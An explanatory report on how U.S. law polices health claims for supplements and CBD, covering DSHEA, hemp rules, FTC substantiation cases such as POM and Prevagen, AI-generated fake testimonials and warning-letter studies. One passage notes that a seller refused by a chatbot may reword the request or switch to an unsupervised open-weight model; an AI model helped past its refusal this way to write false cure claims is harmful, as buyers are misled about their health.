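# Generative AI and Unsubstantiated Health Marketing of Supplements and CBD

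## How supplements and CBD are sold and who checks their claims

Dietary supplements are products that people take by mouth to add vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids, fish oil or a mixture of these to their diet. Companies can sell them in the United States without any official finding that they work. Cannabidiol, or CBD, is a non-intoxicating compound from the cannabis plant. Shops sell it in oils, gummies, drinks, creams and capsules, often on the same shelf as supplements. Sellers of both promise better sleep, calmer nerves and less pain. Good trials support some of those promises. Many others are unsubstantiated, meaning that the seller lacked adequate evidence when making them, even if they later prove true.

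Sellers of patent medicines made unsubstantiated health claims in the nineteenth century, but since about 2022 generative AI has made such advertising cheaper to produce. These models, which produce text, images, audio or video from a written instruction, can draft a product page in seconds, rewrite it for fifty audiences and create a fictitious doctor to appear in it. The two broad responses are for AI companies to train their models to refuse such work, and for platforms, regulators, courts and payment firms to act against the claims once someone has written them. Both would operate in a market where, under a 1994 law, almost nobody reviews health claims before the public sees them.

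### The 1994 law

That law is the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act (DSHEA). A drug maker must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for food and medicines, that a product is safe and effective before selling it. Congress did not require this of supplement makers. Pharmacy Times notes that supplements, unlike prescription and over-the-counter medicines, go on sale without approval for safety or efficacy. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's safety and the truth of its claims. If the product is unsafe or a claim is false, the FDA has to discover and prove it after the product is on sale.

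Before selling a supplement with an ingredient new to the American market since October 1994, a firm must generally give the FDA 75 days' notice and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. The FDA issued final guidance on these notices in October 2026. Daniells (2026), in *NDI notifications*, describes the guidance as more flexible than before, with 25 years of documented safe use as a suggested benchmark. The notice covers the ingredient's identity and safety, and no one checks at this stage whether it works.

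What a seller may then promise depends on the kind of claim. A disease claim is a statement that a product treats, prevents, cures or diagnoses a disease. It turns the product into a drug in the eyes of the law, and since the FDA has not approved that drug, selling it is illegal. A structure/function claim is a statement that a product supports the normal working of the body, and a supplement seller may make one without approval. Here are three pairs of sentences for the same bottle of turmeric capsules:

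| Structure/function claim | Disease claim |
|---|---|
| "Supports healthy joints." | "Relieves the pain of arthritis." |
| "Helps maintain cholesterol already in the normal range." | "Lowers high cholesterol." |
| "Promotes a positive mood." | "The natural alternative to your antidepressant." |

Both columns describe the same capsules. In the second pair, a few words determine whether the sentence is a disease claim, because the FDA regards high cholesterol as a sign of disease and normal cholesterol as ordinary bodily function. The last sentence on the right names no disease, but it is still a disease claim because it offers the capsule as a substitute for a drug that treats one. Many shoppers would probably take the same message from either column, so the distinction matters more to lawyers than to buyers.

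A firm that makes a structure/function claim must have evidence that the claim is truthful. Within 30 days after the product first goes on sale with the claim, the firm must send the FDA the wording and certify that it has the evidence, though it does not have to submit any. The FDA does not approve the claim, and the firm does not have to wait for a reply. The firm must also print a boldface disclaimer saying that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any ..."

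The placement of that disclaimer has been in dispute. FDA regulation requires the text to stand next to the claim or be linked to it by a symbol such as an asterisk, and to appear on every label panel that bears such a claim. On 11 December 2025, in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the FDA announced that it would stop enforcing the every-panel requirement while it considered deleting it. The agency said it had "rarely, if ever, enforced" the requirement. Firms must still print the disclaimer on the label and link each claim to it.

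The practical pressure had come from private class-action suits. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the main trade association for supplement makers, complained of a recent rise in suits over missing disclaimers on individual panels (*CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy*, 2025). In May 2026 it petitioned the FDA to settle the matter with a direct final rule (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026). No proposed rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the old regulation remains in place, though the FDA is not enforcing part of it.

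### CBD, a drug that shops sell as a supplement

CBD does not fit this scheme. In June 2018 the FDA approved Epidiolex, a purified CBD solution, for seizures in two rare forms of epilepsy. Once a substance has been approved as a drug, or has gone through substantial clinical trials as one, other firms generally may not sell it as a supplement or add it to food unless it was on the market in that form first. The rule protects companies that pay for drug trials from rivals who would sell the same substance over the counter without running trials. In *FDA's evolving CBD position meets the CMS substance access pilot*, the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the FDA applies this rule to CBD and to tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main intoxicating compound in cannabis.

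Two companies, including the well-known CBD brand Charlotte's Web, notified the FDA that they meant to sell hemp extracts as supplements. The agency told both that their products "may not be marketed as or in a dietary supplement," according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. On the FDA's reading, then, a CBD gummy sold as a food or supplement is unlawful regardless of the claims on its label.

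CBD products are nonetheless easy to buy, and many states have passed laws that permit their sale. The FDA has mostly pursued products marketed with disease claims or in packaging that appeals to children.

Sellers can also misuse the evidence for Epidiolex. CBD does reduce seizures in some patients, at a usual maintenance dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 700 milligrams, or 28 gummies of 25 milligrams each. The epilepsy trials are therefore no evidence that one gummy at bedtime does anything, and they were not designed to test CBD for anxiety, pain or sleep.

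The FDA could lift the exclusion by writing a rule. In January 2023 it declined to do so for CBD, saying the existing frameworks for food and supplements did not suit the compound, and asked Congress for a new one. Congress has not created one. In November 2026 the agency used this power for the first time, for a different substance. Stern (2026), in *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate*, reports a proposal to let firms market N-acetylcysteine, an amino-acid derivative, as a supplement after years of uncertainty.

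The FDA has made a much narrower concession for CBD. On 1 April 2026 Commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would not enforce its drug-approval and labelling requirements against certain hemp-derived CBD products in a new pilot scheme under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Participants can supply each patient with up to $500 of eligible hemp products a year, under the direction of the treating physician. The products must be uncontaminated, must not appeal to children, and may carry only the structure/function claims allowed for supplements. Opponents soon sued, arguing among other things that the scheme lacked proper FDA approval. A broader policy on CBD enforcement went to the White House for review in March 2026 and had not been published when Hogan Lovells described it.

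### The new definition of hemp

Congress has changed which CBD products count as legal hemp. A 2018 farm law removed hemp from the federal list of controlled drugs and defined it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the most common form of THC, by dry weight. Manufacturers found that a heavy gummy or a canned drink could stay under that percentage and still be intoxicating. Others used related compounds that the definition did not mention, such as delta-8 THC.

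In November 2025 Congress tightened the legal definition of hemp. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026), the 0.3 percent ceiling now applies to total THC, and a finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. The per-container limit is the stricter of the two. A 30-gram bottle of CBD oil at the old 0.3 percent ceiling could hold 90 milligrams of THC, 225 times the new limit.

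The whole change was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, but in September Congress postponed most of it to 11 December. Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce took effect on the original date. According to *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026), the rest was still on course for the 11th as of 3 December, with no grace period for stock already in stores. CBD products that meet the limits keep their status as hemp. Some "full-spectrum" products, which are extracts that retain traces of THC, will lose that status, and federal law will then treat them as marijuana. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry coalition that wants the limits changed, says they would remove 95 percent of hemp-derived cannabinoid products, a category that includes THC drinks and gummies as well as CBD.

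Congress could still protect some hemp products from the coming restrictions. Angell (2026) reports in *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal* that the administration wants such protections in the year-end funding bill, while 14 Republican senators have urged President Trump to let the restrictions proceed. A bipartisan bill from November would raise the THC limit to 1 percent, set a minimum age of 21 and require testing. Congress had also given the FDA 90 days to publish a list of cannabinoids and guidance on containers. By 9 November, nine months after that deadline, the FDA had still not published them, according to *FDA Is 9 Months Late In Publishing Legally Mandated Hemp Guidance* (Angell, 2026).

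All of this concerns what products contain. A gummy made from pure CBD will still be hemp after 11 December, and the FDA will still consider it an unlawful supplement. A seller who wants to advertise it as a cure for anxiety will face the same checks as before.

### Who polices what

Under an arrangement dating from 1971, the FDA takes the lead on labels and packaging, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, takes the lead on advertising. The FDA also reads websites and social media accounts for signs that a firm is selling its product as a drug. The FTC looks at whether the seller had "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for the claim, and a structure/function claim can fail that test as easily as a disease claim.

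State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer-protection laws, and state legislatures can restrict sales directly. New York, for instance, has barred the sale of weight-loss and muscle-building supplements to minors since April 2024. The Drug Enforcement Administration has authority over cannabis products that fall outside the legal definition of hemp. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body supported by American advertisers, hears complaints, mostly from competitors. It cannot fine anyone, but it can refer an advertiser who ignores it to the FTC. Social networks, search engines and online marketplaces write their own rules for health ads, and they are the only parties listed here that routinely get the chance to review an ad and reject it before it runs.

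People call the supplement market lightly policed because regulators have few staff for the number of products. In February 2019, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb estimated that the market held more than 50,000 supplements, and possibly 80,000 or more, up from about 4,000 around the time of the 1994 law. The FDA office responsible for supplement policy has had a staff of a few dozen, although inspectors from elsewhere in the agency also visit factories. The whole FTC has little more than a thousand employees to cover nearly every industry in the country.

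The FDA's usual tool is the warning letter, a published notice that a firm appears to be breaking the law. The agency tends to send letters about health claims in small batches: 15 to CBD sellers in November 2019, 10 to sellers of supplements for depression in February 2021, and 7 to sellers of heart supplements in November 2022. If it sent 100 a year, each about one product, any one of the 80,000 products on sale would have about a 1 in 800 chance of drawing a letter that year. The FTC acts more forcefully but less often. It had brought just over 200 cases on health-related products since 1998, or about eight a year, according to its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022. That total includes cases on foods, over-the-counter drugs and health apps.

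When Congress changed the definition of hemp, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025) that the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration might both lack the resources to enforce the new definition broadly. It also noted that many intoxicating hemp products had stayed on sale despite earlier warning letters.

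The European Union, unlike the United States, checks health claims before sellers can use them. Under a 2006 regulation, a seller of food or supplements may use a health claim only after the European Commission has authorised it, normally on the scientific advice of the European Food Safety Authority. Sellers may not claim that a food treats or cures a disease. Member states submitted some 44,000 proposed claims, which officials merged into about 4,600. The Commission's main list, adopted in 2012, had 222 entries. Inspectors have a much simpler job than the FTC because they can check whether a claim is on the list, while the FTC has to show that the seller's evidence was inadequate. The system has a large gap, however, because the authorities suspended work on about 2,000 claims for plant ingredients and never finished it. Someone also still has to notice unauthorised ads, since the list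 doesn't stop anyone from posting them.

### One ad in five steps

A small firm that sells CBD gummies might want to reach people who sleep badly. The owner asks a chatbot for a script in which a sleep doctor says the gummies cure insomnia, then gives the script to a video generator. A model can refuse only at this step. If it does, the owner may soften the request, try a different model, download an open-weight one that runs without the developer's supervision, or write the script by hand.

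The owner then puts the claim on the product page and submits the video to a social network as an advertisement. The network can screen the video against its own rules at this point, but no government office sees it. Sellers must notify the FDA of structure/function claims, but a claim to cure insomnia is not one.

The third step is distribution. The network's software chooses who sees the ad and may show it to thousands of people within a day. The network can still remove the video or close the account after user complaints or its own scan, but a copy with a different face and a new opening line may already be running under another account.

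When a buyer pays, the order passes through a card processor or an online marketplace, and either can drop the merchant. Some processors have long refused all CBD sellers because of the compound's legal position. Being dropped hurts a merchant more than losing an ad, because it stops the income from every version of the ad at once.

The last check is enforcement in the narrow sense, which can be an FDA letter, an FTC case, a lawsuit by a state or by customers, or a competitor's complaint. Customers have usually paid by then, though a court can order some of the money returned. The regulator has to find the seller but not every version of the video. A seller who has no fixed address or trades from abroad may never receive the letter.

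## The legal test for a health claim

A regulator who finds the seller must still show that the ad broke the law. For most American advertising, that law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, including false advertisements for foods, drugs, devices and cosmetics. Judge Srinivasan (2015) described the FTC's three-step test in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The FTC determines which claims the ad conveys, then whether those claims are false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and finally whether they are material, meaning likely to affect the decision to buy. The same test applies to structure/function claims and disease claims.

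### What a buyer takes from the ad

An ad's express claims are the ones it states directly. Its implied claims are whatever else a reasonable consumer would take from the ad as a whole, including the product's name, the pictures and the layout. The FTC (1983) set out this reasonable-consumer standard in a policy statement on deception. A seller has to support implied claims as fully as express ones.

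The *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, written by FTC staff in 2022 to explain the law to businesses, gives the example of an invented ointment called "Arthricure". Its ad promises only to maintain "joint health and mobility", but one photograph shows an elderly woman with a walker and the next shows her dancing. FTC staff would treat this as a claim that the ointment dramatically improves arthritis, although no sentence in the ad mentions the disease. They can usually reach such a reading without a survey. The Commission has found deception even where only 10 to 22 percent of buyers would take away the false message.

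Disclaimers seldom fix a misleading health claim. FTC staff give no weight to the FDA's boldface disclaimer when the rest of the ad contradicts it, and they regard "may", "helps", "promising" and "preliminary" as too weak to tell buyers that the evidence is thin. POM Wonderful, the pomegranate company in the 2015 case, relied on such words in a July 2010 *Playboy* advertisement that cited $34 million of medical research and described "promising" results for erectile, prostate and cardiovascular health. The Commission concluded that a significant minority of readers would think the pills treated or prevented disease, because words like "promising" make a study sound good more than they convey its limits. The court agreed. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have been an adequate disclaimer.

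### The duty to have evidence first

In a 1972 decision about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn remedy, the FTC announced that sellers need a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they make it. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, a seller without one would break the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". The FTC (1984) later explained why in a policy statement. People who read that a tablet prevents travel sickness assume the seller has grounds for saying so. If the seller has none, the ad has misled them about that, even if the tablet works.

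To show that a health claim is false, the FTC must prove that it is untrue, and can use evidence from any date. To show that a claim is unsubstantiated, the FTC must prove only that the seller lacked adequate support when the ad ran. For example, if a firm advertises a ginger tablet for travel sickness in March with nothing to back the claim, the ad is illegal even if a university publishes an excellent trial in June showing that the tablet works.

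The FTC would probably not pursue that firm. Under its 1984 policy, it may consider later evidence when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek, and it often regards a complaint as inappropriate when the claim has proved true. But a firm cannot use a trial it commissioned after an inquiry began as its defence.

Nobody has run a good trial of most supplements, so the FTC could rarely prove that one doesn't work. The rule lets it ask the seller for evidence instead and find that there is none. The seller must also have relied on the evidence, which matters when a chatbot writes the claim. An owner who posts a generated sentence about magnesium and sleep without looking anything up has no reasonable basis for it, even if the sentence happens to match a sound finding.

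### How much evidence is enough

If an ad cites specific evidence, the seller must have that evidence. A seller who writes that "two clinical trials" support a product, for example, must have two clinical trials. Lawyers call any suggestion that science has proved a product's benefit an establishment claim. If the claim is vague, such as "clinically proven" or a picture of researchers at microscopes, the seller must have proof that would satisfy scientists in the field.

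An ad that promises a benefit without mentioning proof makes an efficacy claim. The FTC judges how much evidence such a claim needs by weighing six factors from the Pfizer decision: the kind of product, what the seller promises, how much buyers gain if the promise is true, how much they lose if it is false, what the evidence would cost, and how much evidence experts would expect. For a sleeping aid, nearly all of these factors raise the standard. The product affects health, and because sleep varies from night to night and responds to placebos, buyers can't easily tell whether a capsule has worked. People who trust a useless capsule may put off seeing a doctor. The cost of a trial favors a lower standard, but the FTC does not accept cost as a reason to make a claim with no support.

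For health claims, this weighing leads to the standard of "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It means research that qualified experts have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must also be enough good research to support the claim, given everything else known on the subject. A seller therefore can't rely on one favourable study and ignore two better ones that found no effect.

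In the 2022 guidance, FTC staff wrote that sellers will generally need randomised controlled trials on people to support a health claim. These trials assign volunteers by chance to the product or a placebo, ideally without volunteers or researchers knowing who has which. The product group must then do better than the placebo group by more than chance would explain, and by enough to matter to a patient. Customer reviews never count as proof, and experiments on animals or on cells in a dish count only as background. Observational studies, which track what people eat and how their health changes, can suffice if experts in the field accept them and a trial isn't feasible. The guidance gives the example of a supplement for eyesight in old age, for which a trial would take at least ten years and two large observational studies had consistent results.

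### The dispute over trials

Industry lawyers objected at once. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* (2022) contrasted the new text with the FTC's 1998 guide for supplement sellers, under which staff considered all kinds of research and called human trials the most reliable. The law firm accused the agency of holding ordinary products to the standard for drugs and of ignoring court rulings against it. It disclosed that the FTC was then suing one of its clients, the maker of the memory supplement Prevagen. A commentary on the legal site JD Supra likewise argued that many of the guidance's positions do not match binding law.

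Other lawyers saw less change. Cooley, another firm that advises companies, wrote that the basic legal framework had not materially changed since 1998 and that the FTC's cases had refined the standards. Kelley Drye also overstated some of the changes. It described trials as the only evidence that would now suffice, which leaves little room for the eyesight example, and animal studies as off-limits, although FTC staff had said that such studies could provide supporting information.

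The guidance is not binding, so what matters is what courts will accept. Both sides cite the POM Wonderful case. The company had spent more than $35 million on research, including some randomised trials, but its ads left out unfavourable results. In the heart study it favoured, ten patients drank pomegranate juice for a year and nine did not. Plaque in the drinkers' arteries, judged by the thickness of the artery wall, fell by up to 30 percent. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference between juice and placebo. POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure without mentioning either trial, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009.

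The court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's ads were deceptive. Experts in heart disease and urology had testified that their fields require randomised trials before anyone can say that a product treats or prevents disease, and the judges found no reason to overrule the Commission on that point. They also let the FTC require at least one such trial before POM makes any future disease claim.

The FTC wanted to require two trials for every disease claim, but the court refused. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, so the government has to show a reasonable fit between a restriction and its purpose. Srinivasan reasoned that if one large, perfectly conducted trial convinced every expert in the field, requiring a second would keep true and useful information from the public. The court also allowed sellers to advertise weaker evidence if they effectively disclosed its limits.

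POM concerned disease claims. The Commission had expressly declined to decide what evidence general health claims need, and its order did not require randomised trials for them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), which campaigns for limits on business regulation, took the decision as a sign that courts may resist such a requirement for claims about general health and nutrition. Critics of the guidance also cite a 2015 federal ruling in favour of Bayer. The government argued that Bayer's digestive claims for a probiotic breached an earlier settlement with the FTC, but the judge would not read a requirement for randomised trials into the settlement's wording. FTC staff answer that the ruling concerned one settlement. Kelley Drye replies that the settlement used the same definition of competent and reliable scientific evidence as the guidance.

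The FTC has the stronger argument on disease claims. The cases its staff cite also cover weight loss, pain relief and hair removal, where courts have required controlled trials. The critics have a point about milder claims, because appeals courts have not clearly held that a firm needs a randomised trial to say that a capsule "supports healthy joints", and staff guidance cannot settle the question on its own. The dispute does not affect an ad in which an AI-generated doctor promises to cure insomnia.

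### Nine years of Prevagen

The long case over Prevagen concerns claims closer to that unsettled ground. In January 2017 the FTC and the New York attorney general sued its manufacturer, Quincy Bioscience, over eight statements, including that Prevagen improves memory and that clinical evidence shows this. *Maker of Brain Supplement Prevagen Asks Appeals Court to Affirm Dismissal* (Long, 2018) reported that the company had run a placebo-controlled trial of 218 people on nine cognitive tasks. Overall, the people taking Prevagen did no better than those on placebo. Quincy relied on results from subgroups with little or no impairment, and the complaint alleged that the researchers had made more than 30 comparisons after the main analysis showed no benefit.

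A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2017, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived it in February 2019. According to HBW Insight's *FTC's Prevagen Complaint Revived*, the supplement industry had hoped the appeals judges would rebuke the FTC for its standard of proof, but they did not.

The case reached a jury in early 2024. According to *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm Mintz, the jurors found that all eight statements lacked competent and reliable scientific evidence and tended to deceive. They found only two materially misleading, both about memory problems associated with ageing. In November 2024 the judge ordered Quincy to stop using all eight statements, and in December he confirmed that the order applied nationwide. He refused to impose penalties.

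All sides appealed. At the hearing on 26 February 2026, Quincy argued that the court could not ban six statements that the jury had found immaterial, and New York asked for another chance to seek money. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) reports that the judges questioned whether the company had been cleared on those statements, since the jury had also found them unsupported. The judges appear not to have ruled by early December 2026.

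The verdict gives some support to the FTC's approach to softer claims, because a jury applied the usual scientific standard to statements about memory and clear thinking and found that they did not meet it. But it is a weak precedent, because the jurors decided whether one company's evidence was good enough, and the appeal is mostly about materiality, the reach of the order and penalties. A ruling on the appeal could leave open whether every structure/function claim needs a randomised trial.

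The case also shows the limits of an order against particular words. Quincy kept using the eight statements after the trial, and almost eight years passed between the complaint and the injunction. In November 2025 New York tried to stop a new slogan, "For Your Brain". The judge refused in January 2026 because the slogan involved facts that the original judgment did not cover.

### One ad, eight claims

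An invented advertisement of forty words for a valerian capsule shows how the test works:

> Tired of lying awake? Doctor-formulated valerian capsules help you fall asleep faster. In a clinical study, users slept 42 minutes longer. "I threw out my sleeping pills after a week," says Maria, 58. All natural, so there's no groggy morning.

Its author may think of this as one claim about sleep. A lawyer would find at least eight.

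| Claim | Express or implied | Evidence the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| The capsules help you fall asleep faster. | Express | A randomised trial of this product, or a close match, that measured time to fall asleep |
| Users in a study slept 42 minutes longer. | Express | A sound study with that result, at the dose on sale |
| The capsules treat insomnia. | Implied by "lying awake" and the sleeping pills | Randomised trials in people with insomnia |
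| The capsules can replace sleeping pills. | Implied by Maria's words | Trials against those drugs, and evidence that patients can safely stop taking them |
| They work within a week. | Implied by Maria's words | Trial results at one week |
| Maria is a real customer with a typical result. | Implied | A real Maria, and data on what most users experience |
| They cause no grogginess the next day. | Express | A trial that measured next-day drowsiness |
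| A doctor designed the product. | Express | A qualified doctor who did so, using relevant expertise |

Suppose the seller has two studies. In one, 30 people took either 900 milligrams of valerian extract or a placebo each night for a month, and the valerian group slept 42 minutes longer than the placebo group. The seller advertises one 300-milligram capsule a night. The trial may be good evidence about 900 milligrams, but it doesn't show what a third of that dose does. FTC staff ask whether the dose and formulation match, and the agency has acted on much larger gaps. In one case, a firm made claims about 100 milligrams of an omega-3 fat for a children's product that contained 100 micrograms, a thousandth as much.

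The seller could fix the dose by telling customers to take three capsules, but the trial would still be small. With about 15 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad sleepers can move the average a long way. No fixed number of trials or volunteers is required, so experts would have to judge whether this trial was enough, and they would want to see the other study.

In that study, 200 people took either the 300-milligram capsule or a placebo, and the two groups slept equally well. The seller's analyst then divided the volunteers by age, sex, weight and other traits, made 20 comparisons, and found that women over 55 slept significantly longer on valerian. This finding is weak support for an ad featuring Maria, 58, because it could easily be due to chance. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5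 percent of the time. If the capsule did nothing, the probability that at least one of 20 independent comparisons would pass that test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real subgroups overlap, so the exact figure would differ, but it would still be far above 5 percent.

A finding of this kind can justify a new trial in women over 55, but not the ad. The larger study is the seller's best evidence on the capsule as sold, and it counts against the claim. A seller who advertised the 42 minutes and left out the 200 volunteers would repeat POM's mistake.

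### When a model writes the copy

The valerian ad would break the law whether a copywriter or a chatbot wrote it, because the FTC judges an ad by what buyers understand, not by the author's state of mind. An honest mistake doesn't excuse the seller either. When the FTC seeks only an order to stop, without money, liability is strict, and it need not prove that anyone knew the claim was misleading.

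Matthew Tupper, POM's president, argued that one of the owners had the final say over the ads and that the FTC had not proved Tupper knew they were misleading. The court held him personally liable. He had edited advertising copy, managed the marketing team's daily work and had authority to decide which ads ran. The owner of a small supplement firm who asks a model for a script and uploads the video is in a weaker position than Tupper, because the owner cannot argue that someone else had the final say.

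The closest human parallel is probably a paid blogger. In one example in the guidance, a company pays a blogger to try its supplement without telling her what to say, and she writes that it cures acid reflux. The company has no evidence for this and is liable for her claim. A seller should expect the same treatment if its chatbot adds a cure claim the seller didn't request or invents a clinical study. Inventing a study is worse, because it turns a plain efficacy claim into an establishment claim with no study behind it.

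Ad agencies, retailers, expert endorsers and others who take part in the marketing can be liable, as well as the seller. It is harder to say whether a company that only supplies the writing tool should be liable, and the FTC has reversed itself on this in the case of Rytr, an AI writing service.

### Customers and doctors who do not exist

A customer's sincere testimonial is not scientific evidence. The seller must have proof that the product works and, if the customer did unusually well, must disclose what a typical buyer can expect. FTC staff give the example of a woman who really lost 16 pounds on a supplement, when users in a good trial lost four pounds more than those on placebo. A small-print "Results not typical" would not be enough disclosure.

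A testimonial from an AI persona, such as a generated Maria, is false whether or not the product works. Since October 2024, an FTC rule on reviews and testimonials has barred businesses from creating consumer testimonials that misrepresent whether the speaker exists or has used the product. Maria's testimonial for valerian breaks the rule on both counts. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), a vice president of the National Advertising Division similarly said that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product".

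A clear label could correct the impression that Maria is a real person, but her story about a week of better sleep would still be false. The seller would have to drop the story and use her only as a presenter. Buyers would still infer health claims from what she said, and the seller would need evidence for them.

The FTC's ban on fake testimonials covers those attributed to consumers and celebrities, so an AI-generated doctor who speaks only as an expert falls mainly under the general ban on deception. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an expert must have the qualifications that the ad implies and must have examined the product as others in the field would. A generated doctor has no medical licence and has not examined the product.

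### What the seller stands to lose

The FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop the claims and to have evidence for future ones. The agency can also seek corrective advertising and, in extreme cases, a ban from part of the business. A court, for example, barred the television salesman Kevin Trudeau from infomercials for three years. Anyone who violates an order risks civil penalties.

Getting customers' money back has become harder for the FTC. For decades it sought refunds directly in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that this section does not authorise them. The FTC's claim for money in the Prevagen case failed as a result. It can still pursue refunds by winning an administrative case and then suing, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.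 According to Mintz, the FTC has sued jointly with state attorneys general more often since 2021, because many states can still seek money.

The FTC has also revived an older power to seek penalties. If it has already ruled in a contested case that a practice is deceptive, it can fine another company that engages in the practice knowing of that ruling. To establish that knowledge, in April 2023 it sent almost 700 marketing companies notices about unsupported product claims, with past decisions attached. Brett, a vice president at the National Advertising Division, put the possible cost at about $50,000 per violation. The notices did not accuse the companies of anything, but the companies would now find it hard to claim they did not know of the rulings. The notices do little about sellers who never received one, which probably includes those who open a new account for each product.

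Inventing a customer's testimonial is riskier for that seller than making an unsupported claim. Under the rule on testimonials, the FTC can seek penalties without first sending a notice if the seller knew or should have known that the conduct was forbidden. It can also ask a court for refunds, because *AMG Capital* did not remove that power in cases where a seller breaks a specific rule.

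## Warning-letter records: what sellers claimed and what they did next

Few sellers of supplements or CBD face an FTC suit over their claims. They are more likely to get a warning letter in which the FDA names the products, quotes the claims from the firm's website or social media accounts, and explains why those claims make them unapproved drugs. The firm has 15 working days to reply and say how it has fixed the problem. The FDA does not impose a fine in the letter, but it warns that it may seize the goods or ask a court for an injunction.

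The FDA posts its warning letters online, creating a dated public archive of sales copy. Some researchers have tallied the quoted claims by what they promised. Others have gone back to the sellers' websites months or years later to see whether the claims were still there.

### What the letters quote

*Health Claims About Cannabidiol Products* (Wagoner, Lazard and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 39 warning letters that the FDA issued about CBD products between 2015 and 2019. Cancer came up in 34 of them, diabetes in 28, and pain, inflammation and arthritis in 26 each. The letters covered more than 125 health problems in all. The FDA objected in 12 letters to a claim that CBD works as an antipsychotic. Nearly all the violations were on company websites, and 22 letters also cited social media.

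Cancer claims account for 87 percent of the letters, but this doesn't show their share of the market, because the FDA tends to go after the most dangerous promises. A seller who offered a calmer evening would have been much less likely to get a letter than one who offered to shrink a tumour, and sellers the agency never noticed are missing from the records. The letters also don't record how many people saw a claim or bought the product, or whether anyone gave up a medicine because of it.

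*Unsubstantiated health claims for COVID-19 infections are led by cannabidiol* (Tran, Sheikhan and colleagues, 2021) collected a larger set of 130 FDA letters about COVID-19 products from March 2020 to August 2021. The FDA cited a website in 128 of the letters, Facebook in 49, Twitter in 20 and Instagram in 15. It objected in 115 letters that the claims lacked scientific support. No letter cited television, radio or print, which reflects where the agency looked more than where sellers advertised.

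CBD was the largest category in that set, with 15 letters, or about one in nine. The others covered products such as silver, copper, cod liver oil, tea and "blessed waters". The CBD sellers made conflicting claims about its effects. Seven letters quoted claims that it reduces inflammation, six that it boosts the immune system, five that it fights viruses, and two that it suppresses the immune system.

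### Sellers whom no regulator had picked

To learn how common such claims were, researchers had to choose sellers without regard to what they claimed. For *Selling cannabidiol products in Canada* (2021), Zenone, Snyder and Crooks searched Google in January 2020 for "buy CBD Canada" and a similar phrase. They went through the first 20 pages of results for each and kept the Canadian sites that sold CBD directly to customers. With two government shops that the search had missed, they had 70 websites and 2,165 products. Sellers made at least one medical or therapeutic claim in the descriptions of 53.3 percent of the products, and they named 171 conditions in total.

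The Canadian shops and the FDA's letters give very different pictures of which claims were common:

| Condition | Share of the 39 FDA letters on CBD, 2015–2019 | Share of 2,165 Canadian product descriptions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 87% | 8% |
| Diabetes | 72% | 2% |
| Arthritis | 67% | 8% |
| Inflammation | 67% | 25% |
| Pain | 67% | 38% |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies count claims. A letter can draw on a firm's whole website and its social media, while each Canadian percentage is a share of single product descriptions. That doesn't explain why pain was the most common claim in the Canadian shops and cancer was the most common in the letters, as one would expect if the FDA wrote mainly to the sellers making the most serious claims.

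The 53.3 percent includes claims about stress, sleep and mood, some of which an American supplement seller could lawfully make in structure/function form. These milder claims were still unlawful in Canada, where the Cannabis Act bans promotion that could give the impression that cannabis has health benefits.

One description of a CBD lollipop listed 24 medical conditions, including epilepsy, hepatitis C and HIV. Another, for capsules, cited a study in which 32 percent of the mice given CBD developed diabetes, compared with all of the untreated mice. That study could not support a claim about people under the FTC's test.

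The claims also depended largely on who ran the shop. The government-run shops of British Columbia, Alberta, Ontario and New Brunswick listed 158 CBD products between them, and Zenone and colleagues found none presented as a treatment or cure. Several small private shops presented every product that way, though they were selling much the same compound.

The closest American equivalent is a small study by Amann, Kruse and colleagues (2022), *CBD Retailers in NC Promote CBD Online to Treat Pain*. They drew three CBD retailers at random from the Google results for each of North Carolina's ten largest cities, and report medical claims on 39.4 percent of the websites and softer claims about wellbeing on 35.7 percent. They give the number of websites as 25, but the percentages fit 28, which would mean 11 sites made medical claims. With so few sites, the true share making medical claims in those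 cities could easily be a quarter or more than half.

"Pain" was by far the most frequent medical word in the North Carolina product descriptions. "Epilepsy", the condition for which CBD has the best evidence, appeared twice. Most of the products contained less than 1,000 milligrams of CBD per package, which is under a day and a half's supply for an adult at the epilepsy dose.

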